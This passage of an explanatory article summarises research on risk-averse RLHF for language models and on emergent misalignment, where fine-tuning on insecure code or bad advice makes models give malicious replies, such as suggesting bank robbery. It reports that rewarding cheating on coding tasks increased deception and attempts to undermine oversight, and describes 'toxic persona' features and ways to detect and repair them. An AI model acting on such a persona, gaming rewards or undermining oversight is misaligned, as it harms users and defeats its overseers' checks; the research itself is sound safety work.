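| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 47.4 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training did better on both tasks, but its perplexity on film reviews was about 7% higher than with ordinary RLHF. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2, which focuses training on a smaller tail, raised the average reward over all test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. The film results varied considerably between the three training runs, so the improvement in toxicity is better established than the improvement in sentiment.

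The largest model tested was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Its score on negative film prompts was −1.51 after ordinary RLHF and −1.11 after risk-averse training, while perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. This was a single run on 70% of the training data.

Perplexity doesn't capture every loss of quality. One prompt described a film as awful and its plot as stupid, then broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". The reward model gave this continuation a high score for positive sentiment, although it contradicted the rest of the review.

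The "tail" in these tests also consists of difficult prompts rather than rare replies. The researchers reported the average result on prompts that were already negative or toxic. If an ordinary prompt drew a terrible reply once in 10,000 attempts, that reply would almost never come up in training, and this test would probably miss it too.

### One model with an adjustable level of caution

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, address rare replies more directly by calculating CVaR separately for each prompt. During training, the model writes 32 replies to a prompt and learns mainly from the worst of them. It also receives α as an input, so a developer can ask for more caution in a medical chatbot than in a story-writing tool without training two models.

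The method uses another formula for CVaR, which avoids sorting the replies:

CVaR = max over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(η − R, 0)]

The threshold η separates the tail from the other replies. Suppose one reply earns a reward of 0, one earns 4 and eight earn 10, and α is 0.2. The worst two rewards average 2. If η is 4, only the reply with a reward of 0 falls below the threshold, by 4, so the average shortfall across all ten replies is 0.4. The formula then also gives 4 − 5 × 0.4 = 2. A small second network learns a suitable threshold for each prompt and level of α.

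The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. The table shows its average scores for the worst 20% and worst 80% of the 64 replies to each prompt. The safety score comes from a model that rates harmfulness, and the film score is the estimated probability that a review is positive.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
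|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The film results show that the average score can rise even as the worst replies get worse. Training with an α of 0.9, which is close to ordinary RLHF, raised the score for the worst 80% of replies from 0.57 to 0.89 but lowered it for the worst 20% from 0.52 to 0.29. Training with an α of 0.1 improved the worst replies but led to a smaller broader gain. There was no such trade-off in the safety results, where the model trained with an α of 0.1 did better on both measures. Film scores again varied widely between runs.

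The risk-conditioned model scored nearly as well as separate models trained for each level of α, with about 1% more parameters. But these scores measure only the quality that training rewarded, so they don't show whether the model became less helpful in other ways. The researchers also had no human ratings.

They repeated the tests on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported similar results. For the untrained, prompted and risk-averse models, all 28 safety scores for Pythia-2.8B are exactly 0.05 higher than those for Pythia-70M, and the Llama scores are 0.11 to 0.13 higher. Separate training runs on different models would normally produce less regular differences, so these results need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

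Even the strictest setting covers the worst 10% of replies, while the failures that concern developers of large chatbots are far rarer. A group of 32 replies has only a 0.3% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies. Training could focus on such failures only if red-teaming or importance sampling found them first. Liu and colleagues also point out that no accepted rule exists for choosing α and that someone could misuse the setting to make a model less cautious. They recommend restricting it to a tested range in medical, legal and emergency services.

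### Emergent misalignment

Training can also make harmful replies more common in areas the developer didn't intend to change. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

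Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it with their own secure and insecure answers to the same requests. Only the insecure answers made the model misaligned, so the extra coding practice was not the cause. They then trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and got a stronger effect. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Good advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice subtle errors in training data.

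The researchers tested each model on 44 questions that might draw out harmful replies, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model counted the replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The resulting rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, and they depend heavily on the model and training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which the rate was 4.75% after low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 21.4% after full fine-tuning of a model with 32 billion parameters.

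Accidental flaws in real training data may be less dangerous than these experiments suggest. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned beforehand. Training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

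### Why the harm spreads

One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes how training on answers that contain security flaws could then affect replies on other subjects. An assistant that inserts such flaws is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic, so the training strengthens those traits.

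Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and compared the activity before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million patterns, they selected ten that strongly affected misalignment and named the most influential one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers also sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

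In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on the same content rewritten as artificial questions and answers did. The format may matter because it presents the villain's words as the assistant's own.

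*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead argues that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning on bad advice a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, that version misbehaved in a few narrow areas and had a misalignment score of 7%.

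The evidence for a misaligned character is stronger but also incomplete. Drake and Eberstadt removed the corresponding internal pattern throughout training, which lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% with low-rank fine-tuning and from 21.4% to 9.8% with full fine-tuning. In the low-rank case, removing a random pattern left the rate at 4.4%. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes another experiment in which steering a smaller model away from the character during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. This suggests that suppressing a known bad pattern during training can backfire, though the result comes from one run per condition.

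In OpenAI's tests, misalignment was easier to repair than to prevent. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment. Checking for the toxic persona pattern also sometimes revealed a problem before the 44 questions did. A company that fine-tunes a coding assistant needs to run such checks on subjects other than code, because testing its code would not show that it had started giving dangerous advice.
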